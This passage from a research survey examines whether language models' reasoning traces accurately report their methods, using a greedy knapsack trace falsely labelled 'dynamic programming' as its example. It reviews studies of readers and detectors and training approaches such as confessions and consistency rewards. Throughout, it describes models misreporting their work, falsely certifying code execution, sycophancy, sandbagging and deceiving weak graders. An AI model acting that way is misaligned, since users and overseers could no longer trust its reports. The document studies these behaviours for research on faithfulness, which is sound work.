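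If the model were indifferent to the truth, its trace would contain no attempt to establish whether it had done the work, and it would make the same claim whether it had or not. Making the same claim in both cases isn't enough to show indifference, because a liar would do that too. To distinguish indifference from lying, we have to look for any sign that the model had registered the truth.

To test for confabulation, a researcher could show the model another system's answer and ask how that system probably got it. If the model gives the same account as it does for its own answers, it is probably describing how such answers are usually reached rather than how it reached them. A trace in which the model reconstructs its method from the answer would also be evidence of confabulation.

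Some false claims make little sense as attempts to deceive. No user is likely to believe that o3 ran code on its own laptop. But a human programmer could truthfully write that they ran code on their laptop, so the model may have been imitating human writing. Training could also have rewarded such claims if graders failed to penalize them. Both explanations could be true, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model already produces some of the time.

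The timing of a claim also matters. In the greedy knapsack trace, "I'll use dynamic programming" comes before the steps, so it is a plan that the model fails to carry out. "The dynamic programming solution is 30" comes after them, so it is a false report. By then the model can use the greedy steps as input, but nothing in the trace suggests that it detected the mismatch. The trace therefore doesn't particularly support the idea that the model was lying, and it fits either indifference or confabulation.

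## Do readers notice when the stated method is false?

Readers often overlook faults in written reasoning, and they overlook missing steps more often than contradictions. The sign of a false method claim is usually a missing step, so readers probably fail to notice many of these claims. This is an inference from studies in which the planted faults were wrong sums, false premises and gaps, not wrong names for methods.

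### What the name of a method adds

A reader who doubted the greedy knapsack trace could try other loads until one beat 30. The words "dynamic programming" make this seem unnecessary. The reader then seems to need only to check that the model carried out the method correctly, and the obvious way is to check the sums, which are all correct. A careful reader can therefore end up more confident in the wrong answer than someone who checked nothing.

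To catch the false label, the reader has to know that dynamic programming would have computed the best load without item A, and notice that the trace never does. Someone who knows this could probably have solved the problem without help. The readers who rely most on a method's name can't tell whether the steps match it.

Familiar language may also persuade readers by itself. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) speculate that people recognize phrases a human expert would use, infer that the model is reasoning, and conclude that its answer must be right. A method's textbook name is one such phrase, although their experiment did not test names separately.

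### Missing steps are hard to see

In the largest of these experiments, *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people recruited online one picture each, with a short scenario and a model's explanation of why the behavior was morally acceptable or unacceptable. Some explanations were sound. In the others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated how much they would trust the system with similar judgments.

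| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Some readers reported errors even in sound explanations. Compared with that baseline, removing a step raised the share of readers who reported errors by about 24 percentage points, and adding a contradiction raised it by about 54. Readers who missed a fault trusted the system almost as much (3.12) as those who saw a sound explanation. The researchers acknowledge that some of the missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state. Moral judgments about pictures are also very different from knapsack problems.

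Readers who know what dynamic programming involves can see that the steps in the greedy trace conflict with the method it names. Other readers don't know which steps to look for, so they may not notice that any are missing.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone. Readers reported errors 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged and 40.5% when it was confident. These averages probably include sound explanations, since they are too low to cover only faulty ones, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. But the effect was strongest for missing steps, so a confident opening like "I'll use dynamic programming to guarantee the best value" may make readers less likely to notice that the method is never carried out.

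A smaller study tested an error more like a false label. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 working adults to judge ChatGPT's responses to 15 critical-thinking questions. In seven responses, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the steps before it intact, so the two conflicted. They estimated that readers caught the error 54% of the time in medium-length responses, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. The effect of length is uncertain because there were only two or three faulty responses of each length, so one easy question could change the result. The evidence is stronger that readers missed many of these conflicts, even though their whole task was to decide whether each response was correct.

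Readers can do much better with some types of error and some formats. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic or general knowledge. Some solutions contained one planted error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and participants had to pick the step containing it. When the solution was a plain series of steps, they identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported errors in only 7.7% of the correct solutions.

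Readers did worse when the model first wrote a plan and then carried it out. They found 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct solutions, yet more people chose this format as their favorite than any other. A stated plan, like a named method, tells readers what the steps are supposed to do, and this may make them less likely to question the steps. But the samples are small (95.5% is what 21 out of 22 would give), and the researchers planted the errors in each format separately, so some may have been harder to find. Finding a wrong sum also takes only arithmetic, so a reader who finds every one could still accept the greedy trace.

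### Does visible reasoning make people too trusting?

Palod and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who can't easily check an answer. They gave 125 high school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Each of the five groups saw a different kind of explanation.

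| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper's detailed results, reasoning traces made people accept more right answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so the accuracy of their judgments rose from 53.8% to 60.4%. Even so, people who read a full trace accepted more than half of the wrong answers. These results don't support the abstract's description of traces as persuasive but not informative because they increase acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. That description fits the one-sided arguments better.

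Palod and colleagues also asked whether each explanation helped the reader understand how the AI had reached its answer. Readers said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the traces. This result is more troubling for method claims because a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments to defend answers that R1 had already given. The text that readers found most helpful for understanding how R1 reached its answers had no part in producing them, so readers were rewarding what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

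Longer explanations can also raise readers' confidence without making them better judges. In Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 301 people estimated how likely a model's answers were to be correct. With the models' usual explanations, people gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one only 59–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time. When the researchers varied the length, long explanations made people more confident than short ones, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54% with a long explanation, against 57% with only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" or a less certain version of it).

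The models in that experiment are old, but the result is about readers. A trace full of correct ratios and subtractions could have a similar effect on them, regardless of the method stated in it.

### Guessing which steps mattered

To know how a model reached its answer, a reader has to work out which parts of the trace influenced the rest. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can do this, using 80 participants and 50 multiple-choice questions. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solving grade-school math problems. For each question, the researchers had deleted earlier sentences from a trace one at a time and had the model regenerate the next sentence. Participants saw four earlier sentences and had to pick the only one whose removal changed the next sentence.

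Participants were right 29% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and none reached 50%. Taking longer didn't help, and neither did a background in science or familiarity with AI. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

The test behind these results uses an unusual idea of influence, in which a sentence influences a later one if deleting it changes how the model continues. In one example, a runner does sprints of 60 meters, and the target sentence gives the length of each sprint. A reader would naturally pick the earlier sentence that mentions 60 meters, but deleting that sentence made no difference because the model could still read the distance in the original problem. The test's correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because the model continued differently without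 it. A reader who picked the sentence about 60 meters had understood the arithmetic but failed to predict how a deletion would change the model's output.

The study is therefore good evidence that people can't infer a model's internal process from its trace, but weak evidence that they can't identify the method written in it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, asked a similar question, but their judges were language models, not people. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed the chance of reaching the answer that the model eventually gave:

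importance = chance of that answer after the step − chance before it

To estimate these chances, they had the model continue from each point 50 times. In one trace, a sentence about a possible error in the problem setup made no difference. A later, very similar sentence about a possible error in the coordinates of point A raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, because it led the model to a sign error. Only about 1.8% of the steps in one of the main test sets changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

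Four Qwen models then tried to pick out those steps from the text. Without special training, even the best scored only a ninth to a sixth of the highest score that measurement noise would allow. Training helped, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. Du and colleagues looked at the 0.5% of steps that the trained models ranked as most important. In traces with wrong answers, 55–60% of these steps really were important, compared with 8–16% in traces with right answers. The difference may partly reflect an easy clue, since models often settled on a wrong answer in the sentence that announced it.

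Importance in this sense also differs from whether the answer depends on a step. Suppose a model always fills in the knapsack table correctly. Its chance of answering 48 is already close to 100% before it writes f(2, 5) = 24, so that step has almost no importance. But if someone changed the 24 to 4, the answer would fall to 30. A judge who correctly called the step essential to the method would therefore be wrong by this measure.

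### Do models make better readers?

In 2023, models were poor at finding mistakes in reasoning. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 reasoning traces from Google's PaLM 2 and asked five models to identify the first mistake in each, if there was one. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% accuracy. In one trace, a model had to put four words in alphabetical order and dropped "hypochlorite". Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where such mistakes were. The models were much better at correcting a mistake once they were told where it was.

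Newer models are better at this, but they catch some kinds of error more often than others. Park and colleagues gave their faulty explanations to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model caught 70–94% of contradictions but only 30–68% of missing steps. When the researchers repeated the test five times on a smaller set, the models caught the contradictions every time but never caught most of the missing steps. The human readers had the same weakness. The test differs too much from the one in 2023 to measure progress exactly, and stronger models have appeared since.

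The share of missing steps that models caught depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. They caught 31% when asked generally to find errors and 79% when the prompt described the possible types of error, with no increase in false alarms. A prompt that asked specifically about missing steps caught 90%, but it also produced false alarms on half of the sound explanations. A model that reads the greedy trace may therefore miss the false claim if asked whether the reasoning is correct, but catch it if asked what dynamic programming requires and whether the trace contains it.

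Some automated detectors estimate whether an answer is false without checking the reasoning for mistakes. They use signs such as the model's output probabilities, its stated certainty, or how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question several times. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, found that these detectors often work less well when the model reasons in writing first. The study did not involve human readers. Detection got worse in 440 of 768 comparisons (57%). Detectors that compared repeated answers were affected less than those that relied on the model's own assessment.

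One of their examples closely resembles a false claim of method. A model gave the wrong title for the actor Walter Matthau's first film. When prompted to reason in steps, it added that it was relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The question came without any documents, so the model had probably not consulted either source.

A method's name can also mislead a classifier that sorts traces by method. Suppose a researcher uses one to label the algorithm each trace follows, in order to count false method claims. The greedy knapsack trace mentions dynamic programming in its first and last sentences, so the classifier may label it "dynamic programming". Because that label matches the claimed method, the researcher would count the false claim as true. Using several classifiers wouldn't help if they all relied on the name. Human raters face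 the same risk, and one who doesn't know the algorithm has little besides the name to judge by.

### When explanations help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't make this easy. This fits the results for planted errors, since anyone can check a sum in a plain list of steps. It fits less well with Palod and colleagues' finding that people who said they could not solve a problem judged the answer correctly 58.9% of the time with a full trace and 46.7% without one. They may have noticed signs of trouble in the trace, such as repeated reversals, without being able to verify the solution.

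Vasconcelos (2022) concludes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit. In five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze, and how often they accepted wrong advice depended on the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. Checking a method claim takes a lot of effort, because the reader may have to learn the method first.

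An explanation can also help by giving readers a reason to doubt the answer. People who saw arguments for and against R1's answers accepted the fewest wrong ones, but the gap of seven percentage points could easily be chance, since each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues found stronger evidence for wording that matched the model's internal confidence. When they analyzed only cases where the wording expressed doubt at low confidence and assurance at high confidence, people's estimates were closer to the models' actual accuracy. Such wording might not help readers notice a false method claim, since a model can be confident in its answer and still misname its method.

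The most useful addition to the knapsack trace would be one that readers can check without knowing any algorithms. Three items allow only eight combinations, so a model could list the weight and value of each combination, and anyone could see that B and C together beat A. With 20 items there are 1,048,576 combinations. A reader could still check that a load fits and add up its value, but couldn't rule out a better one.

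## How can a stated method be checked, and can models be trained to report it accurately?

A reader can expose many false method claims with a few extra questions or a short program. These checks reveal more about how a model tends to solve a problem than about how it reached one answer. Researchers have trained models to report what influenced them. The models' reports improved greatly on the kinds of cases used in training and much less on others. The training did not cover the names of algorithms, so the results apply only indirectly to method claims.

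### Questions a reader can ask

Suppose a model packs items A, B and C into a bag of capacity 10 and claims to have used dynamic programming. A reader can ask it for f(2, 5), the best value that A and B can give at capacity 5, which is 24. A model that filled in the dynamic programming table already has this number, but one that packed greedily can easily work it out when asked, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used dynamic programming.

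It is better to ask for the value before the model gives its total. If the model writes f(2, 5) = 24 and then answers 30, it has contradicted its own table, because adding C to that 24 gives 48.

A reader can also change the problem and see whether the answer changes as the stated method requires. The table shows the answers two greedy rules would return, along with the optimum.

| Version of the problem | Highest ratio first | Lightest first | Optimum |
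|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity 10 | 30 | 48 | 48 |
| Capacity 11 | 54 | 48 | 54 |
| Capacity 10, A worth 40 | 40 | 48 | 48 |
| Capacity 10, B worth 20 | 30 | 44 | 44 |

At capacity 10, the ratio rule misses the best load, but the lightest-first rule happens to find it. At capacity 11, the reverse is true. A tester therefore needs to test both capacities, and a model could still be using a third rule that nobody thought of.

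Changing a value also helps to catch a model that has memorized the answer to a familiar problem. If A's value rises to 40, the optimum stays at 48 because the best load leaves A out, but the ratio rule's answer rises. If B's value falls to 20, the optimum falls by 4 and the ratio rule's answer stays the same.

A model that tried all eight combinations and called that dynamic programming would pass all of these tests. Each new question also starts a new calculation, and the model may use a different method.

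### Running the method as code

A reader can ask the model to write its method as a program, then compare the program's results with a brute-force search on small random problems. With ten items, the search tries only 1,024 combinations. The ratio rule found the best load in about three-quarters of Duchnowski and colleagues' random knapsacks. On similar problems, a greedy program would pass ten tests in a row about 6% of the time and twenty in a row about 0.3% of the time. The comparison can also expose a faulty recurrence, such as the one that packs A twice.

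A program that itself uses brute force would pass on a small problem, but its running time would reveal the method on a larger one. Thirty items have more than a billion combinations, while a dynamic programming table for 30 items and a capacity of 100 has 3,030 cells. Reading the code is the surest way to identify the method.

Epoch AI's *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms* describes a similar check for programs that find prime factors. The verifier repeatedly multiplies two new primes and runs the submitted program in a fresh process, with the product as its only input. A program that only stored the factors of a few well-known numbers would fail.

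These tests check only the program. If the model wrote the code after giving its answer, the code may have nothing to do with how the model found that answer.

### When a right answer is enough

Some answers come with a certificate, which is evidence that lets anyone confirm the answer without knowing how the model found it. For example, anyone can confirm that 1861 and 3407 are factors of 6,340,427 by multiplying them, whether the model tried every divisor or guessed.

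A short argument proves that no load can be worth more than 48. If the packer could cut items into pieces, the best value at capacity 10 would be 49.2, so no load of whole items can exceed that. The values 30, 24 and 24 are all multiples of 6, so the value of any load is too, and the largest multiple of 6 below 49.2 is 48. A reader who follows this argument can check the answer without the table or the model's account of its method. Most knapsack problems don't have such a simple proof, and the method may then be the main reason to trust the answer.

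The method matters for its own sake when someone has prescribed it. An auditor told to open 50 files individually hasn't done the job if they make one batch call instead, even if the report lists every error. The method also matters in teaching, because a student who learns from a greedy trace labeled "dynamic programming" will learn the wrong method, even when the answer is right, as it is at capacity 11.

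### Programs and logs

One way to make a stated method accurate is to compute the answer from it. The model translates the problem into a program, and ordinary software runs it. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this "hard execution" in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, and write that it ensures faithfulness but can limit a model's flexibility. For instance, a question about whether an apology sounds sincere has no obvious translation into code.

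The guarantee covers only what happens inside the program. Handing the work to Gurobi helped GPT-4o find the best load far more often, but a model can still misread the problem, misname the method in its code, or report a different number from the one the program returned.

For actions such as opening files, the best evidence is a log written by the software that runs the tools, which the model can't edit. The model's own report is a poor substitute. An appendix by Halstead and Westover lists prompts that seem to make reasoning models lie about their process. One contains a program that starts at 2 and keeps doubling, modulo 10,007, until it reaches 3. The prompt instructs the model to run the code rather than simulate it, and to certify that it did. If the log contains no run of the program, the certification is false.

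A log can't show whether the contents of a file affected the model's report. To find out, a tester can plant errors in the files, as Shin did, or change a file and see whether the report changes.

### Giving the grader more than the text

A reward based only on text can't distinguish true claims of method from false ones. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) therefore tested a reward model that also receives evidence about what influenced the answer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra problems and a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use them.

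The base model used them anyway, and its responses rarely acknowledged it. When the researchers generated 16 responses to each problem and kept the one a reward model scored highest, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Some of the gain came from choosing better solutions, but accuracy was still 15 percentage points higher when the book contained the right solution than when it didn't.

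To give the reward model more evidence, the researchers ran each problem again with an unrelated solution in the book. If the answer changed in a way that suggested the model had relied on the book, they added an admission of this to the original response before the reward model scored it. They then trained the model on the reward model's preferences.

They also tried this on questions where the model had to choose a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about professions, and the added sentence clearly helped there. With one of their two reward models, ordinary training raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 13.7% to 20.8%. With the added sentence, the share was 10.7% or 12.3%, depending on the rule for adding it. The sentence made little difference on the algebra problems, where the share was 24.8% before training, 27.2% after ordinary training, and 28.3% or 23.6% with the added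 sentence.

### Training a trace to predict other answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a trace if it helps another model predict what its writer would do with a different question. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers make two versions of a question. In the simplest setting, one contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the other doesn't.
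2. The model answers both.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the trace and answer for the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the other version. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
4. If it is wrong, the model rewrites its own trace, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator's prediction right.
5. Training makes the faithful traces more probable and the unfaithful ones less probable.

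The model may keep following the cue, as long as its trace makes this clear. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and suggests that it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed, and its trace didn't show that the user's opinion had changed its answer. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's view, and then agreed with the user.

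Hase and Potts measured how well the simulator could detect the influence of cues:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared)

For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, this score rose by 31 to 48 percentage points on four datasets. On one, a set of logic problems, the simulator detected 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Telling a model how the test worked also helped, but much less than training.

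The simulator's accuracy rose much less, by about 2 points, when the second question was a more general variation, such as one that asked for the least of something instead of the most. On two of the four datasets, it rose because the model's answers became easier to predict, not because its traces became more informative. Training on one kind of variation did not improve results on the other. Training with cues that favored an option raised the score on cues that argued against one only from 53% to 57%. The models seem to have learned to report certain influences without learning to describe their reasoning in general.

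The same idea could work for method claims. Suppose a model packs greedily at capacity 11, gets 54 and writes that it used dynamic programming. A simulator relying on that claim should predict 48 for capacity 10, but the model will answer 30. If the trace named the ratio rule, the simulator could predict 30. Training would then favor the accurate name, provided that the second question is a separating instance. But a simulator might ignore the name and predict from the steps, so researchers would have to test whether changing the name changes the prediction. Hase and Potts's simulators also answered without written reasoning by default, which would work poorly for knapsack problems.

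### Making descriptions and behavior agree

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing for training models to be self-consistent, treat this as part of a broader approach. Ordinary training scores each response separately. They want developers to score groups of related responses as well:

objective = ordinary training objective + λ × consistency score

The number λ sets how much weight consistency gets. One of their proposals fits method claims closely, though they intended it for scientific discovery. A model makes predictions, then states the rule behind them, perhaps as a program. Running the rule on the same inputs shows whether it reproduces the model's predictions, and each mismatch lowers the score by one point.

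If a model claims to use dynamic programming but packs by ratio, it would lose only one point in a test at every whole-number capacity from 1 to 16, because the two methods give different results only at capacity 10. The choice of inputs therefore matters at least as much as the scoring rule. The model could recover the point by reporting that it uses the ratio rule or by switching to dynamic programming. Either change would make its claim true, but only switching would give the user a better load.

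Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score well on consistency by giving overly cautious answers that never contradict anything. For example, "I considered each item carefully" is compatible with almost any amount of processing. They suggest combining consistency with rewards for being helpful and specific.

Consistency training can also preserve a fault. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models they had deliberately made to misbehave. The training generally reduced cheating on tasks but increased sycophancy, such as confirming a user's wrong answer to a greatest common divisor problem. Depending on the kind of training, sycophancy fell in only 12–42% of runs.

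Those methods mostly reward agreement among a model's own outputs, whereas Pres and colleagues propose comparing a model's description with its behavior. If a model always packs greedily and always calls it dynamic programming, its outputs already agree, so rewarding agreement could make the false label harder to remove.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately from the answer. After the model responds, a system message prompts it to write a report, or "confession". The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the report, so an admission can't lower the reward for the answer, even if the model cheated to get that reward.

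In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but did not reliably meet the count. Its confession reported both the labels and the failure to meet the requirement. The labels resemble false claims of method because they suggest that the model had counted the words.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke misbehavior. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. If this is a share of all responses, the model failed to confess a larger share of its violations. For example, if it broke instructions in 40% of its responses, it would have failed to confess 11% of those violations.

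*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, explains why a model might not learn to deceive the second grader too. An honest confession is easier to write and verify than an elaborate lie. Suppose the grader accepts a false denial half the time but accepts a true confession 80% of the time, because the model can point to what it did. Confessing then earns more reward on average, even though the grader is easy to fool.

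In one experiment that supports this, OpenAI trained a model using a weak grader for both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to deceive the grader about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures to follow instructions.

The training mainly affected cases in which the model had misbehaved. Barak and colleagues found that after training, the model was less often unsure whether it had misbehaved and more often linked the misbehavior to an instruction it had broken. It may have become more honest, or just more thorough. Its results got worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly because of borderline cases in which it admitted giving wrong answers but not its reason.

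Confessions would probably work best for false method claims that a model can recognize. If a user asks for dynamic programming, the report should include that instruction, and the model may be able to reread its steps and see that it packed greedily. But if the user asks only for the best load and the model says unprompted that it used dynamic programming, the report may leave out that claim. Barak and colleagues warn that models may not confess to things nobody thought to ask about. OpenAI also found that most failed confessions came from genuine confusion, so confessions may not help much when a model misdescribes what it did without realizing it.

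Confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a small set of extra weights to report honestly. It switches those weights off while the model answers, so the training can't change the model's ordinary behavior.

### Does training improve the trace or only its appearance?

A reward for honest-looking traces might teach a model to write more convincing ones without changing how it reaches its answers. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the term "faithfulness bias" for reward models' tendency to score plausible explanations higher than faithful ones. It concludes that no current approach reliably improves faithfulness on more comprehensive measures.

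Sivakumaran and colleagues tested this concern by rewarding the model Qwen3-14B for mentioning hints that had changed its answer. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, the share of such answers that mentioned the hint rose from 56.7% to 71.2%. But the model's answers came to depend less on its written reasoning. A score for how much of that reasoning the model needed to answer correctly fell from 0.580 to 0.503, and a score for how much inserted mistakes affected the answer fell from 0.621 to 0.587. Both scores also fell on the other three benchmarks.

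A different reward worked better. The researchers cut off each reasoning trace at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and had three other models continue from there. The original model received a higher reward when the others reached its answer. Training with this reward increased mentions of hints and generally made answers depend more on the trace, although the reward targeted neither. On its own, it lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points, but separate training on correct answers more than made up for this loss.

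These results count against the view that training can only improve appearances. But the greedy knapsack trace could still score well under this reward. Once it has packed A and written that 4 units of capacity remain, other models that continue from there will probably also answer 30, despite the false name. The false name would lower the reward only if the trace were cut early enough for another model to read "dynamic programming", carry it out and answer 48.

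Rewards that depend on more than the wording have had mixed results:

- *Drop the Act* (2026) used a fixed probe of the model's activations to filter rewards and reduced writing after the model had settled on an answer by 11–100% across four subject areas. This addresses when the model reached its answer, and a shorter trace can still name the wrong method.
- *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) gave models that process images and text credit only when a right answer came with a consistent trace. Training collapsed onto easy strategies, such as following captions that the researchers had added.
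- Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained a small model to decide whether to join a conversation. It earned a bonus when its final decision was correct and differed from the one it made with its reasoning cut short. They found no measurable gain in faithfulness, and the effect on its decisions was no larger than the variation between training runs.

Mendi and Bent also note that the model learns nothing when every attempt gets the same reward, because their algorithm, like DeepSeek-R1's, scores attempts relative to one another. This could affect training on method claims, since a model that packs greedily but writes "dynamic programming" in all 16 attempts would never produce an honest attempt for the training to favor. Hase and Potts's rewriting step could solve this problem by adding an accurate trace that the model would not have written by itself.
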